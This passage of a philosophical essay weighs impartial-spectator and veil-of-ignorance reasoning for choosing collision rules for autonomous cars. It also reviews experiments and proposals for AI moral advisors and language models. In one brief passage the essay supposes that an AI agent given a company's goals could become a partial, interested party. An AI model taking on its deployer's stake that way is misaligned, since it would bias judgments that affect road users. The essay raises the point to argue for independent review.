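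Smith does appeal to utility elsewhere, when he defends what he calls the spectator's irregularities of sentiment as useful. For example, the spectator blames a careless person more when the carelessness happens to hurt somebody. Sayre-McCord argues that this is consistent, because Smith can point to the benefits of judging as the spectator does without making benefit the spectator's standard.

Rawls's complaint applies more strongly to Harsanyi's chooser. Averaging turns five people's lives into one person's possible outcomes, so the passenger's death becomes a bad outcome that the chooser has a one-in-five chance of getting. Giving everyone equal weight would not satisfy Rawls, because enough small gains could still outweigh one person's ruin.

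Keeping people separate also has drawbacks. A spectator might consider the five complaints one at a time and side with whoever would lose most. The passenger would lose 98 percentage points of survival chance if the car swerved, and each pedestrian would lose 94 if it braked. The passenger has the strongest single complaint, so on this view the car should brake, however many pedestrians there are. A spectator who finds this absurd could round the two losses to the same figure and then count people. That may be common sense, but the decision to count does not come from sympathy alone.

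Smith's earthquake example does not help with this decision either. Saving a finger would not justify even one death, so the example does not depend on the death toll being a hundred million.

### Open and closed impartiality

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen preferred Smith's spectator to Rawls's veil because the spectator can come from anywhere. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen called a procedure closed if it considers only the judgments of a group's own members, and open if it also admits the judgments of outsiders. Rawls's original position is closed because the parties all belong to the society whose principles they are choosing. They might set aside their class and talents and still share assumptions that nobody in their society has questioned.

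Attitudes to crossing against a red light are a small example of such assumptions. In Britain, pedestrians may generally do it if they think it is safe, but in Germany the police can fine them for it. A German designer might imagine a spectator who sees the four pedestrians as offenders, while a British designer might imagine one who sees them as careless or unlucky. Open impartiality requires each designer to consider how the case looks to the other. This matters to companies that write software in one country and run cars in another.

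Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, agrees with Sen that Smith's approach requires us to learn the views of people far outside our culture, but doubts that individuals can do this well without help. We form the spectator from the attitudes of the society around us, so it cannot know more than we do, and it cannot see beyond our society unless we learn what is there.

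Smith's account of moral learning makes this worry worse. He says that when we hear everybody around us condemn an action, their agreement satisfies us that we see it in the proper light. This is a sensible way to correct one person's selfishness, but if a whole society shares a prejudice, agreement will only confirm it.

Sen could answer that this is why outsiders are needed. He would be right, but imagining them is not enough, because an imaginary foreigner has only the opinions the designer gives them. To be impartial in Sen's sense, the designer has to talk to actual foreigners.

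### Designers who consult a spectator

Designers can imagine an impartial spectator while they choose a rule, or they can try to build a machine that acts as one. Imagining a spectator is much closer to what Smith had in mind.

Smith thought we are most biased about our own conduct when impartiality matters most. When we are about to act, we are usually too agitated to see the situation as another person would, except in brief glimpses. A designer avoids some of this agitation by deciding months before any collision. But Smith thought we also deceive ourselves afterwards. We dislike thinking badly of ourselves so much that we look away from the evidence, and sometimes persist in an injustice only because we have already committed it. A company that investigates a death caused by its own collision rule will be tempted to find nothing wrong with the rule.

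Adam Smith's remedy for self-deception was to form general rules. People notice which actions they and others condemn, and resolve in advance never to do such things. Designers could similarly imagine many particular collisions from every person's position and look for rules that fit their judgments. After a death, a company could then check its conduct against rules it wrote before it had anything to excuse.

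Smith thought only some parts of morality could be made exact. He compared the rules of justice to the rules of grammar, which a person can learn to follow without error, and the rules of the other virtues to a critic's advice about elegant writing. "Never drive onto a crowded pavement to protect a passenger" might be as exact as a rule of grammar, but there probably could not be such an exact rule for how much danger a passenger should accept out of kindness to a careless stranger.

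Cars also lack much of the information that Smith's spectator uses. In *Adam Smith and Moral Knowledge*, Konow (2009) argues that Smith developed the spectator as a guide to conduct in personal relationships, and that this limits the model. Friends and neighbours usually know something about each other's reasons. A car might detect that the light was red, but it could hardly find out in half a second whether the pedestrians were fleeing an attacker. A designer who wants the car to consider fault therefore has to rely on outward signs, and the car will sometimes treat frightened people as reckless.

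### Machines built to give moral advice

The philosopher Thomas Powers wrote about the prospects for a Kantian machine in 2006 and discussed the idea of a "Smithian machine" in 2013. A Kantian machine could test proposed rules for consistency, a task that suits computers. A Smithian machine would need an equivalent of sympathy, which is much harder to specify.

Giubilini and Savulescu avoid this difficulty by starting from Firth. Their proposed artificial moral advisor is software that would collect relevant facts, apply the user's own moral criteria and recommend the option that fits them best. In one of their examples, somebody who cares about the environment wants to recycle a cup but does not know what it is made of or what happens to the rubbish in a particular bin, so the advisor would find out. It could also question people who have no explicit moral theory and work out rules from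 their answers, and it could rank the options instead of recommending only one.

The advisor would be consistent and free of emotion, like Firth's observer, but it would have no moral standards of its own except a few basic filters to stop people using it for plainly immoral ends. A panel of experts might help to choose these filters. The advice would always take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this", which Giubilini and Savulescu think respects people's autonomy.

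This might work well for shopping, but it does not provide an impartial standpoint for collisions. If a car's advisor followed each passenger's principles, it would amount to a personal ethics setting with better information. Giubilini and Savulescu say that the advisor would be disinterested unless a user instructed it to favour somebody, but a selfish passenger would give that instruction. They also suggest programming it not to advise people to kill, and accept that it would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified, which may include the swerve case.

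Designers could still use such software to learn what their principles imply. Giubilini and Savulescu expect some of the advice to be counterintuitive, and think this would prompt users to revise their principles or their judgments about particular cases. An engineer who favored maximin might reconsider after seeing what it implies in the swerve case.

A machine could instead begin with what people in general believe. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose building human morality into AI by combining programmed principles with judgments the system learns, using the allocation of transplant kidneys as a test case. They worry that ignorance, confusion and bias distort moral judgments. It is fairly easy to say how to correct ignorance, but correcting bias requires a view about which considerations are legitimate. If people give less weight to pedestrians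 who cross on red, a designer has to decide whether this is a prejudice to remove or a moral judgment to keep.

Tomczak's proposal is closer to Smith. An AI system could learn from many more societies and circumstances than any person could experience, and people could consult it when they suspected their own spectator of bias. They would have to be able to question it and understand its answers, and they would remain responsible for what they did. Tomczak sees two serious difficulties. A system that knew only our own society might amplify our faults by repeating them. And if the system's judgment differed from that of a person's own spectator, there might be no way to tell which was better justified.

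Tomczak also doubts that a machine can be a true spectator unless it understands emotions, and suggests a more limited arrangement in which a decision-making system consults several internal moral agents, each dealing with one kind of ethical problem. In a car, for example, one agent might object to any manoeuvre that endangered people on the pavement, and another to any that abandoned the passenger. These objections would be useful when the car had a harmless alternative. In the swerve case, at least one agent would object to each option, so the designers would still need a rule for choosing.

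### Language models and the view from everywhere

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have revived the hope of an artificial spectator. Neuman suggests that a language model might approach impartiality by accumulating people's identities, whereas Rawls tried to reach it by removing them. Developers train these models on text by and about people of many classes, religions and nations, yet a model has no family, inheritance or childhood of its own. Neuman calls this the "view from everywhere", in contrast with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere".

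He gives four explanations of why the view might look impartial, without assuming that it is. The model might really reason as Rawls recommended. It might produce a statistical compromise among the positions in its training text. It might reproduce the outlook of the educated, English-speaking institutions that wrote much of that text. Or its developers might have rewarded talk of fairness and inclusion during post-training, the later stage in which they shape its answers. If a model recommends swerving in the swerve case, we cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is averaging everyone's chances or repeating what most articles about trolley problems recommend.

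In the abstract, Neuman announces data comparing the judgments of people and models, but the draft contains only a design for the tests. Researchers would first ask a model a question without assigning it an identity. They would then repeat the question after telling the model that it was, for instance, rich or poor, and again after telling it that it did not know which position it would occupy. Other versions would specify an equal chance of being each person or chances weighted by group size. To keep the model from relying on associations with familiar groups, researchers could use invented groups, which Neuman calls the Orins, Belans and Taves. They could also describe a society in which a historically dominant group was now the worst off, and check whether the model's answers reflected the change.

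The swerve case would suit these tests well. If researchers swapped the 0.05 and the 0.01, a model that followed maximin would change its answer, but one that averaged everyone's chances would not. If a model changed its answer when researchers changed only the pedestrians' group, from Orins to Belans, it would not be impartial, even if its explanation sounded fair.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with people to evaluate the models' alignment with human values. Agreement with human judgments might make a model's advice more acceptable, but it doesn't establish impartiality, because the model could share the biases of the people it agrees with. To test for impartiality, researchers have to vary what they tell the model about its own position and about who everyone else is.

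Some bias is likely. Neuman points out that training text represents human experience unevenly. Affluent and literate people write and preserve more of it, English has a privileged place in it, and marginalised groups often appear only in descriptions by outsiders. He cites a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, which found that language models' answers reflected the opinions of some demographic groups more closely than those of others. Accounts of traffic collisions add another bias, because a pedestrian who dies cannot describe what happened, while the driver often can.

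Developers could add text from people whose views are missing. But they would have to decide whether to weight voices by population, by vulnerability or by past exclusion, and whether to count hateful views at all. Neuman thinks there is no neutral way to make these choices. Designers would therefore already need an impartial standpoint to build a language model that could give them one.

Even a well-balanced model could lose its impartiality when given a task. Neuman argues that current models may seem impartial partly because they have no lasting stake in anything. An AI agent assigned to improve a company's performance could become an interested party. This is a reason for someone other than the manufacturer to run any model that reviews the manufacturer's collision rules.

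The public might welcome such a reviewer. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes people's reluctance to let AI make moral decisions, including whose life a car should save. But it reports that people sometimes favour AI for checking whether others have complied with moral standards, because they suspect human compliance officers of ulterior motives. They might suspect the AI too if they knew who had paid for it. Their trust would show only that they found the reviewer acceptable, not that it was impartial, since a biased machine can appear to have no motives.

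### Whether a machine can have moral authority

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks the idea of a machine that gives moral advice rests on a misunderstanding of ethics. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If treatment continues, the father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If it stops, he will die and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well that night.

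Sparrow finds this a caricature of moral thinking. There would be nothing wrong with using an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, because anybody could do that calculation for Adam, but the decision about his father is Adam's own. If he comes to regret it, he will feel remorse for what he did, and knowing that the app gave the best advice available will not comfort him.

Sparrow thinks good moral advice also depends on who gives it. We listen to people whose lives show that they understand what is at stake, and the same words can be profound from one person and glib from another. A machine has not lived such a life, and has no face or voice through which we could tell whether it was wise. At most, its advice is like a book's. AdamSmithWorks' *Artificial Sociality* makes a related point about Smith's account, in which moral sentiments grow out of real social life. A robot might imitate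 these sentiments at all the right moments without having them.

Sparrow's argument is more persuasive about Adam than about a collision rule. Adam has to decide about someone he loves, while an engineer writes a rule for strangers and owes them reasons they can examine for themselves. Sparrow accepts that theoretical advice, such as an explanation of expected utility, is equally valuable from any source, and much of the reasoning about collision rules is theoretical in this sense. If moral authority always required a life history, Firth's ideal observer would have no moral authority either. Sparrow might accept that conclusion, but his objection would then apply to ideal observers in general, not just artificial ones.

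Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* argues that deferring to a machine spectator keeps people from developing their own moral judgment. We have to imagine Smith's spectator for ourselves, and we learn to judge by making that effort. A pedestrian will care more about whether a collision rule is fair than about whether writing it made the engineer wiser. Still, engineers who stopped practising moral judgment would be less likely to notice when the machine's advice was bad.

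Sparrow's claim about responsibility is harder to dispute. Since he thinks machines cannot feel remorse or answer for their decisions, he holds their designers or users responsible for whatever they do, including in situations that nobody foresaw. Even if a company had a language model examine its collision rule from the position of every road user in the city, the company could not excuse itself to a dead pedestrian's family by saying that the model had made the decision. Sparrow adds that when the ethical stakes are high enough, this responsibility may be a strong reason not to use the machine.

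## What people choose when they do not know their position

A company that cannot pass its responsibility to a machine could ask people how the machine should behave, but it would need to stop them from favouring themselves. Surveys that ask whether people would buy a car that sacrifices its passengers cannot do this, because buyers know they will be the ones inside. Since the 1980s, some researchers have either hidden from people what position they would hold or asked them to imagine not knowing it. Rawls and Harsanyi predicted different choices, and the results are also divided. Most people save the greater number in some experiments and help the worst off in others.

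### Saving the greater number

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested whether imagining that they do not know their own position changes the moral judgments people make afterwards. They used a trolley problem, a medical dilemma, a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and a policy for autonomous cars. In the medical dilemma, according to The Ladders, taking one patient off oxygen would save nine others.

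Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, describe the earlier experiments. In the trolley problem, five people will die unless somebody pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Few people normally approve of pushing. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want from a purely selfish point of view. Pushing would give them a five in six chance of living, and not pushing a one in six chance. They then judged the ordinary dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done this exercise.

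In the vehicle experiment, 735 people considered a car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. One group imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten people, which meant a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. The other group imagined the reverse odds. Everyone then judged whether it was acceptable to program cars to minimise deaths, and the first group approved more. Both groups had worked with probabilities and imagined both positions, so Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to impartiality.

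This control is clever, but it makes the size of the effect hard to judge. The reversed odds gave people a selfish reason to protect the passenger, which may have reduced their approval of minimising deaths and so widened the gap between the groups. Huang and colleagues' first three experiments are better evidence that the exercise itself changes people's minds, because their comparison groups did no exercise at all.

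The 2021 experiments took place while American hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In the scenario, a doctor has one ventilator left and two patients, a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Whichever patient gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants who did the veil-of-ignorance exercise imagined having a 50 per cent chance of being each patient. The first study had 414 participants. The researchers then repeated it and analysed the answers of 1,256 people. The table gives the results of the repeat.

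| Age of participant | Thought it acceptable to save the younger patient, without the exercise | Thought it acceptable after the exercise | Wanted it for themselves during the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% | 83% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% | 75% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% | 62% |

Without the exercise, people's judgments closely followed their interests, but after it the age groups agreed. This is some of the clearest evidence that imagining a veil can reduce self-serving bias, although the result in the last row is less secure. About 45 per cent of those who did the exercise failed at least one comprehension check, compared with 13 per cent of the others, who had only one check to pass. Excluding everyone who failed a check left just 37 people aged 60 or over who had done the exercise. With everybody included, approval in this age group rose from 33 to 55 per cent, which is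 still a large change.

### Helping the worst off

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had 2,508 people in Britain play a game and did not tell some of them which position they had, so those participants did not have to imagine the veil.

Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields. Some fields had many trees and others had few, and the computer assigned them at random. An AI assistant would add to some players' harvests, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. The assistant could "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the dense fields, or collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Half the participants knew their field when they chose, and the rest learned it only afterwards. Participants believed that a bigger harvest would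 earn them a bigger bonus, though the researchers later paid everyone the maximum of £1.50. In most of the studies, they also believed that the other three players were people, but these players were bots.

The researchers ran five versions of the experiment. The table gives the odds that people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, divided by the odds for people who knew their field.

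| Study | Main feature | People analysed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic game, described in text and charts | 209 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Real-time game in which participants moved a figure around a field | 707 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | 196 | No significant difference |

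The first figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, and the larger studies suggest a smaller effect. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) presents the research with a chart in which almost three quarters of the people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. The chart's description gives the share without the veil as almost a quarter, but also describes that bar as about half the height of the other, which would make the share more than a third.

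A cautious person might help the worst off to protect themselves, and a left-wing person might do so from political conviction. Weidinger and colleagues therefore asked participants about their politics and their attitude to risk. In the first study, attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and political orientation for at most 2.5 per cent. Mentioning fairness, equality or equity when explaining the choice accounted for 51 per cent. One participant wrote that, not knowing their own field, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

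The political result is encouraging because it suggests that people who vote differently might agree on a rule. The comparison between fairness and risk is weaker because participants explained their choices afterward, and someone who has just picked a principle for helping the disadvantaged will naturally describe it as fair. Their explanations may partly restate the choice, whereas a general question about taking risks is not tied to the choice in this way. A separate experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, is better evidence that caution is not the only motive. People behind a veil gave the worst off more priority when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves.

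People still favoured the disadvantaged players when they knew these players were bots, to whom nobody can be unfair. But in Study 5, when the charts of who would get what did not include the words "most disadvantaged", the veil had no clear effect. The study was small and may have missed a real effect. Still, a company that consulted the public on collision rules would have to worry that its wording had influenced the answers.

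### Who kept their choice

Rawls thought that people who chose principles behind the veil would still endorse them after learning their position. After the game, Weidinger and colleagues tested this by telling participants that they had a new field and asking which principle they would choose for another round. The interesting cases are participants who had benefited from their original principle but would now do better under the other one.

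In the second study, 66 per cent of people who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept to this principle when it no longer suited them, compared with 30 per cent of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the other group kept to their principle.

The veil may have sorted people by their motives without strengthening anyone's commitment to helping the worst off. People who already knew that they had a sparse field had a selfish reason to choose the principle, and many of them probably had no other. People behind the veil did not know their field, so more of those who chose the principle must have liked it for its own sake, even before anyone changed fields. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping the principle.

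The veil made no significant difference to loyalty when participants knew the others were bots, or when the principles had neutral labels.

### Three manoeuvres for one car

An experiment can show which of the two rules people prefer in a collision only if the rules lead to different actions. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) designed such an experiment in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*. A traffic light fails, and a car with one passenger approaches three pedestrians without enough time to brake. The car can perform three manoeuvres, and 239 Italians compared them using these chances of survival. The averages were added for this report.

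| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| Minimise deaths | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% |

Maximin raises the lowest chance of survival from 1 to 38 per cent, but leads to nearly one extra death on average. Every participant chose three times. For the first choice, they saw only the numbers, without knowing which belonged to the passenger. For the second, they knew which numbers belonged to which role, but not which role was theirs. Before the third, the researchers told half of them that they were the passenger and the other half that they were a pedestrian, who would have a 1 per cent chance of survival if the car protected the passenger.

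| What participants knew | Protect the passenger | Minimise deaths | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the numbers | 4% | 64% | 33% |
| Everybody's role except their own | 6% | 52% | 42% |
| That they were the passenger | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| That they were a pedestrian | 5% | 72% | 23% |

Most people minimised deaths when they did not know their position, though a large minority preferred maximin. Once they knew their position, they moved towards options that protected them, but most of the passengers still did not choose the manoeuvre that was safest for them. Similarly, *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes work by Frank and colleagues in which most participants would sacrifice the passenger to save the pedestrian, even when judging from the passenger's point of view.

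Bruno and colleagues had expected the opposite pattern. They called the first veil thick and the second thin, and predicted that people would favour maximin behind the thick one, as Rawls did. But their thick veil hid much less than Rawls's. Participants knew that there were four people and could see each one's chances, so they could calculate an average. We can learn little from the result about what people would choose if they could not estimate the odds.

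The rise in support for maximin after the roles appeared is harder to explain. Bruno and colleagues suggest that labels made the people seem less like entries in a calculation, which encouraged participants to share the risk. Participants may also have read the odds differently. The researchers told them they had even odds of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians, which could mean a one in four chance of being each person or a one in two chance of being the passenger. On the second reading, a participant's own chance of survival would be 50 per cent if the car minimised deaths and 49 per cent under maximin, so minimising deaths would offer them almost no advantage. But this cannot fully explain the rise, because protecting the passenger would then offer a 66 per cent chance of survival, and hardly anybody chose it.

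Everyone also saw the scenarios in the same order with the same numbers, so some may have changed their answer just because the researchers had asked again. After a follow-up study, Bruno and colleagues concluded that the veil's effect seems to depend on the order in which people learn the facts.

### Why the answers differ

The experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. In Huang, Greene and Bazerman's vehicle dilemma, somebody is certain to die whatever the car does, so the worst position is equally bad either way. Maximin therefore gives no reason to prefer either option, but leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next-worst positions, favors saving the nine. In the ventilator dilemma, the worst result is dying at 25 if the older patient gets the machine and dying at 65 if the younger one does, so a person who applied maximin to whole lives would also save the younger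 patient. Someone who followed leximin could give the majority's answer in all of these experiments and still help the disadvantaged players in the harvesting game.

The experiment with three manoeuvres is therefore the most informative about cars. Its maximin option gave everyone at least a 38 per cent chance of survival, but only 33 to 42 per cent of people behind a veil chose it. In the swerve case, the maximin option is braking, which raises the lowest chance of survival only from 1 to 5 per cent. Support for braking would presumably be even lower, though nobody in these experiments faced that choice.

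The stakes also differ. A player who gives up the largest harvest loses some trees, worth at most a small bonus, and may gladly accept that loss to help someone in a poor field. People who reject the manoeuvre that minimises deaths lower their own chance of survival by 22.5 percentage points, if they are equally likely to be anyone involved. A person could sensibly give up trees to help someone worse off and still choose to minimise deaths, much as Rawls thought maximin suited some decisions and not others.

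Huang and colleagues stated the odds and explained what they meant for the participant's own survival, which makes the average very easy to see. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object to the odds themselves. As Bruno and colleagues summarise the criticism, a participant with a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian has an obvious selfish reason to save the pedestrians, so the exercise encourages selfishness. Martin's own experiments gave people even odds of being a passenger or a pedestrian, and people who could consider both positions still tended to minimise deaths.

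Each design suits a different question. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being each person, so a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger is the right figure for testing his argument, which relies partly on self-interest. Even odds between the two roles would give one passenger as much weight as nine pedestrians together, and a selfish person with those odds would brake in the swerve case. But even odds can help show whether people care about numbers for unselfish reasons. If one group or the other must die, a person with even odds has the same chance of living either way, so any preference for saving nine must come from something besides their own survival.

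The options on offer matter as well. Weidinger and colleagues gave people only two principles, and accept that a compromise might have been more popular. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's well-known experiments suggest that it would. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes one with 34 groups of five students, who compared four principles for distributing income:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
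- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between rich and poor.

The students knew their chances of landing in each of five income classes, from 5 per cent for the rarest to 50 per cent for the most common. In practice rounds, they chose a principle, a random draw assigned them a class, and the researchers paid them a dollar for every $10,000 of imaginary income. According to Weidinger and colleagues, Frohlich and Oppenheimer found support for combining a guaranteed minimum with maximisation.

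A guaranteed minimum is attractive when everyone can have an income high enough to live on. In emergencies, a comparable guarantee is often impossible. In the swerve case, a rule that guaranteed everyone a 10 per cent chance of survival would exclude both actions, so it would not help the designer choose between them.

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* also proposes repeating experiments of this kind with AI agents in place of people. This might show which principles groups of agents agree on, but it would not confirm or refute a finding about students.

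### Stakeholders and onlookers

In *Whose impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) compared people behind a veil of ignorance, Smith's spectator and Firth's ideal observer in a German laboratory with 192 students. Of the three, only people behind the veil have something to lose.

Each group had three stakeholders, who began with unequal, unearned sums of money. In the most unequal round, these were 0, 20 and 100 units. Each person in the group then proposed how to divide another 180 units among the stakeholders, and the computer carried out one proposal at random. Stakeholders did not know which starting sum was theirs. A fourth person in each group also made a proposal but received a fixed payment. Some of these outsiders, called ideal observers, always had 40 units of their own. Others, called impartial spectators, received a low, middle or high sum as the stakeholders did, but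 knew which. The researchers hoped that this shared experience would let the impartial spectators sympathise as Smith's spectator does.

A proposer could always make all stakeholders equal. In the most unequal round, for example, giving them 100, 80 and 0 units would leave each with 100. Ideal observers made stakeholders equal in 68 per cent of their decisions, veiled stakeholders in 57 per cent and impartial spectators in 54 per cent.

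The stakeholders' attitudes to risk explain part of the difference. Those who enjoyed taking risks proposed more unequal divisions, apparently hoping to start with the most. Total income was the same under every division, so nobody could defend inequality as a way to make the group richer. This result supports the worry that judgments behind a veil depend on people's attitudes to risk, whereas risk played only a small role in the harvesting game.

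The impartial spectators had nothing to gain, but they favoured stakeholders whose starting sum matched their own. When they departed from equality, spectators with a low sum gave the low stakeholder about 20 units more than ideal observers did. For spectators with middle and high sums, the bias was about 18 and 7 units. Sharing someone's situation made it easier to sympathise with that person, but not with everyone else. An engineer who drives to work every day might similarly find it easier to imagine being the passenger.

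Smith meant the spectator to enter into every party's situation in turn, so this does not show that his spectator is biased. The ideal observers were not omniscient. The published version of *Whose Impartiality?* calls the two groups "involved spectators" and "detached observers", which describes them better.

Harsanyi thought that an uninvolved judge and a person with an equal chance of every position could evaluate a society in the same way. In *To be or not to be involved*, Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2009) used a questionnaire to test whether people do. According to Aguiar and colleagues, respondents who imagined being detached observers were more willing to accept policies that moved income from the poor to the rich than were those who imagined living with the consequences. In an experiment by Stefan Traub and colleagues, outside umpires minded inequality much less than did people who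 imagined receiving one of the incomes.

Detachment made people more egalitarian in one experiment and less so in two others. One reason may be that Aguiar's observers had to correct an arbitrary inequality with new money, while Amiel's respondents judged policies for an imaginary society. A company therefore cannot assume that a panel of onlookers would recommend the same rule as a panel of people behind a veil.

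Onlookers may have less need to pretend that they do not know their position. In *The Moral High Ground*, James Konow reports an experiment on real policy questions in which spectators showed no bias. People with a stake were biased at first, but giving them morally relevant information reduced the bias until it was no longer significant. Irrelevant information reduced it less. If this holds for autonomous cars, designers might do better to give people more information about everyone in a collision than to withhold it.

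### Whether people can set their identity aside

Unlike Rawls's parties, participants in experiments know their own age, tastes and attitude to risk, and an experimenter can only hide some other fact or ask them to pretend. In the harvesting game, players behind the veil did not know which field they had, so they did not have to pretend. Experiments on collisions have to rely on pretence because researchers cannot randomly assign people to be hit by cars.

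In the ventilator experiment, Huang and colleagues gave every participant the same imaginary chance of being either patient and asked them all to answer selfishly. Yet 83 per cent of the youngest group wanted the doctor to save the younger patient, compared with 62 per cent of the oldest. Participants' real ages seem to have affected what they wanted even behind the veil.

This may reflect knowledge as well as bias. A person of 65 may know better than a person of 25 how good the years after 65 can be. Harsanyi's chooser ought to value those years as the older patient would, so older participants may have done the exercise more accurately. But they might remember the years between 25 and 40 less vividly, so younger participants could judge those years more accurately. An experimenter who sees only the answers cannot tell whether a participant has failed to set aside who they are or has used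 their experience well.

Hiding people's position from them removes one source of error in their choices, but not biases unrelated to identity. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that biases in how people think about ambiguous risks affect both their choices behind a veil and their moral intuitions about particular cases. Someone who habitually exaggerates small dangers will still do so when they do not know whether they are the passenger.

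Participants may also share assumptions that the veil in an experiment does not remove, which is Sen's complaint about closed impartiality. About 88 per cent of Bruno's participants held a driving licence, their average age was 28, and half were at university. Weidinger and colleagues recruited only in Britain, and told PsyPost in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* that they would like to see the experiment repeated in other cultures.

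### From what people choose to what is right

In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their experiments support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The argument is appealing because if people approve of saving the greater number more often when they reason impartially, their usual reluctance looks more like a bias.

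In the ventilator dilemma, people's judgments varied with their age, so there was a recognisable bias to correct. In the footbridge dilemma, the participants were not on the bridge or the track and had nothing to lose whichever action they recommended. The exercise changed their judgments, but it cannot have done so by removing their self-interest. The shift fits two other explanations equally well. Greene and colleagues could argue that people are partial to the one victim they imagine touching, and that the exercise leads them to give the five on the track equal attention. Somebody who thinks it wrong to use a person's body to stop a trolley could argue that the exercise distracted people from this by having them consider only their chances of survival.

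The main difficulty with the exercise is its equal odds. Giving each person an equal chance, and considering only who lives, already treats the problem as Harsanyi did. When Huang and colleagues reversed the odds, support for minimising deaths fell, which confirms that the odds matter. The researchers had a good moral reason to call the 1 in 10 version impartial, but that reason came from philosophy, not from the experiment. If the same exercise increased approval of Harris's organ lottery, few people would take this as proof that hospitals should start one.

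Greene told The Ladders that the veil is interesting "if we think that it's good" to make choices that promote the greater good. The veil offers people who do not already think so a way to change someone's mind, but no reason to want to.

In the larger ventilator study, 77 per cent of those who did the exercise wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, but only 61 per cent then judged this morally acceptable. At least 16 per cent therefore made a selfish choice behind the veil that they thought was wrong. They might have been inconsistent, or they might have thought that arriving first gave the older patient a claim that the exercise left out.

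Weidinger and colleagues give a different reason to respect choices made behind the veil, which is that people continue to endorse them. They suggest that such stable preferences have more moral authority. Stability is useful to a company that wants to avoid frequent software changes, but people can also hold a prejudice for a lifetime. Rawls's own test, reflective equilibrium, requires much more than choosing the same principle twice in a game about trees. People have to compare a principle with their judgments about many cases and revise either when the two conflict.

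Konow (2012), in *Adam Smith and the Modern Science of Ethics*, considers whether facts about people's opinions can support moral conclusions. He agrees that what people think does not establish what they ought to do, but suggests that much research on spectators rests on a narrower claim, that "ought can be derived from a subset of what is". That subset is the judgments of people who are well informed and have no stake in the outcome.

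This is a sensible way to choose whose opinions to take seriously, and it explains why a survey of car buyers deserves less weight than the experiments here. But somebody has to decide what belongs in the subset. Aguiar's detached observers and veiled stakeholders were both impartial in some sense, but they divided money differently. A designer who prefers one group's answer needs a view about whether people should bear the consequences of their own judgments, and the experiment does not provide one. Weidinger and colleagues say that their findings do not settle the moral questions, as do Huang and colleagues.

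The findings can still test the factual parts of moral arguments. Leben claims that self-interested people who did not know their position would choose maximin, but most of Bruno's participants did not. He can answer that they saw the number of people at risk, which his thick veil hides, or that they reasoned badly. Either answer is legitimate, but his defense of maximin would then rest on an ideal chooser, and he could no longer say that ordinary people would agree to it if they set their interests aside.

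A company could also use these methods on its own staff. Suppose its engineers favoured braking in the swerve case when they knew which column of the table was the passenger's, but favoured swerving when the columns had no labels. The company would have to ask why the labels changed their choice. The reason might be a good one, such as a duty to someone who had trusted the car, or it might only be that passengers pay the fares.

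## Disagreement among the people affected

Even when engineers agree on a rule, they have to impose it on a city whose residents may disagree. Rawls's parties don't have this problem, because the veil makes them so alike that one can represent them all. This invites the objection that their agreement is built in. Once Rawls has worked out what one party would accept, adding that the others would accept it too gives real people no further reason to comply.

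Real people would still disagree about the swerve case even if none of them knew whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian, because they differ in ways that do not come from self-interest. Some would take a gamble that others find reckless. Some think surviving with severe brain damage is worse than dying, and would not want the car to count every survival as equally good. Some want it to save as many people as possible, while others think it wrong to steer at anyone who would otherwise be safe.

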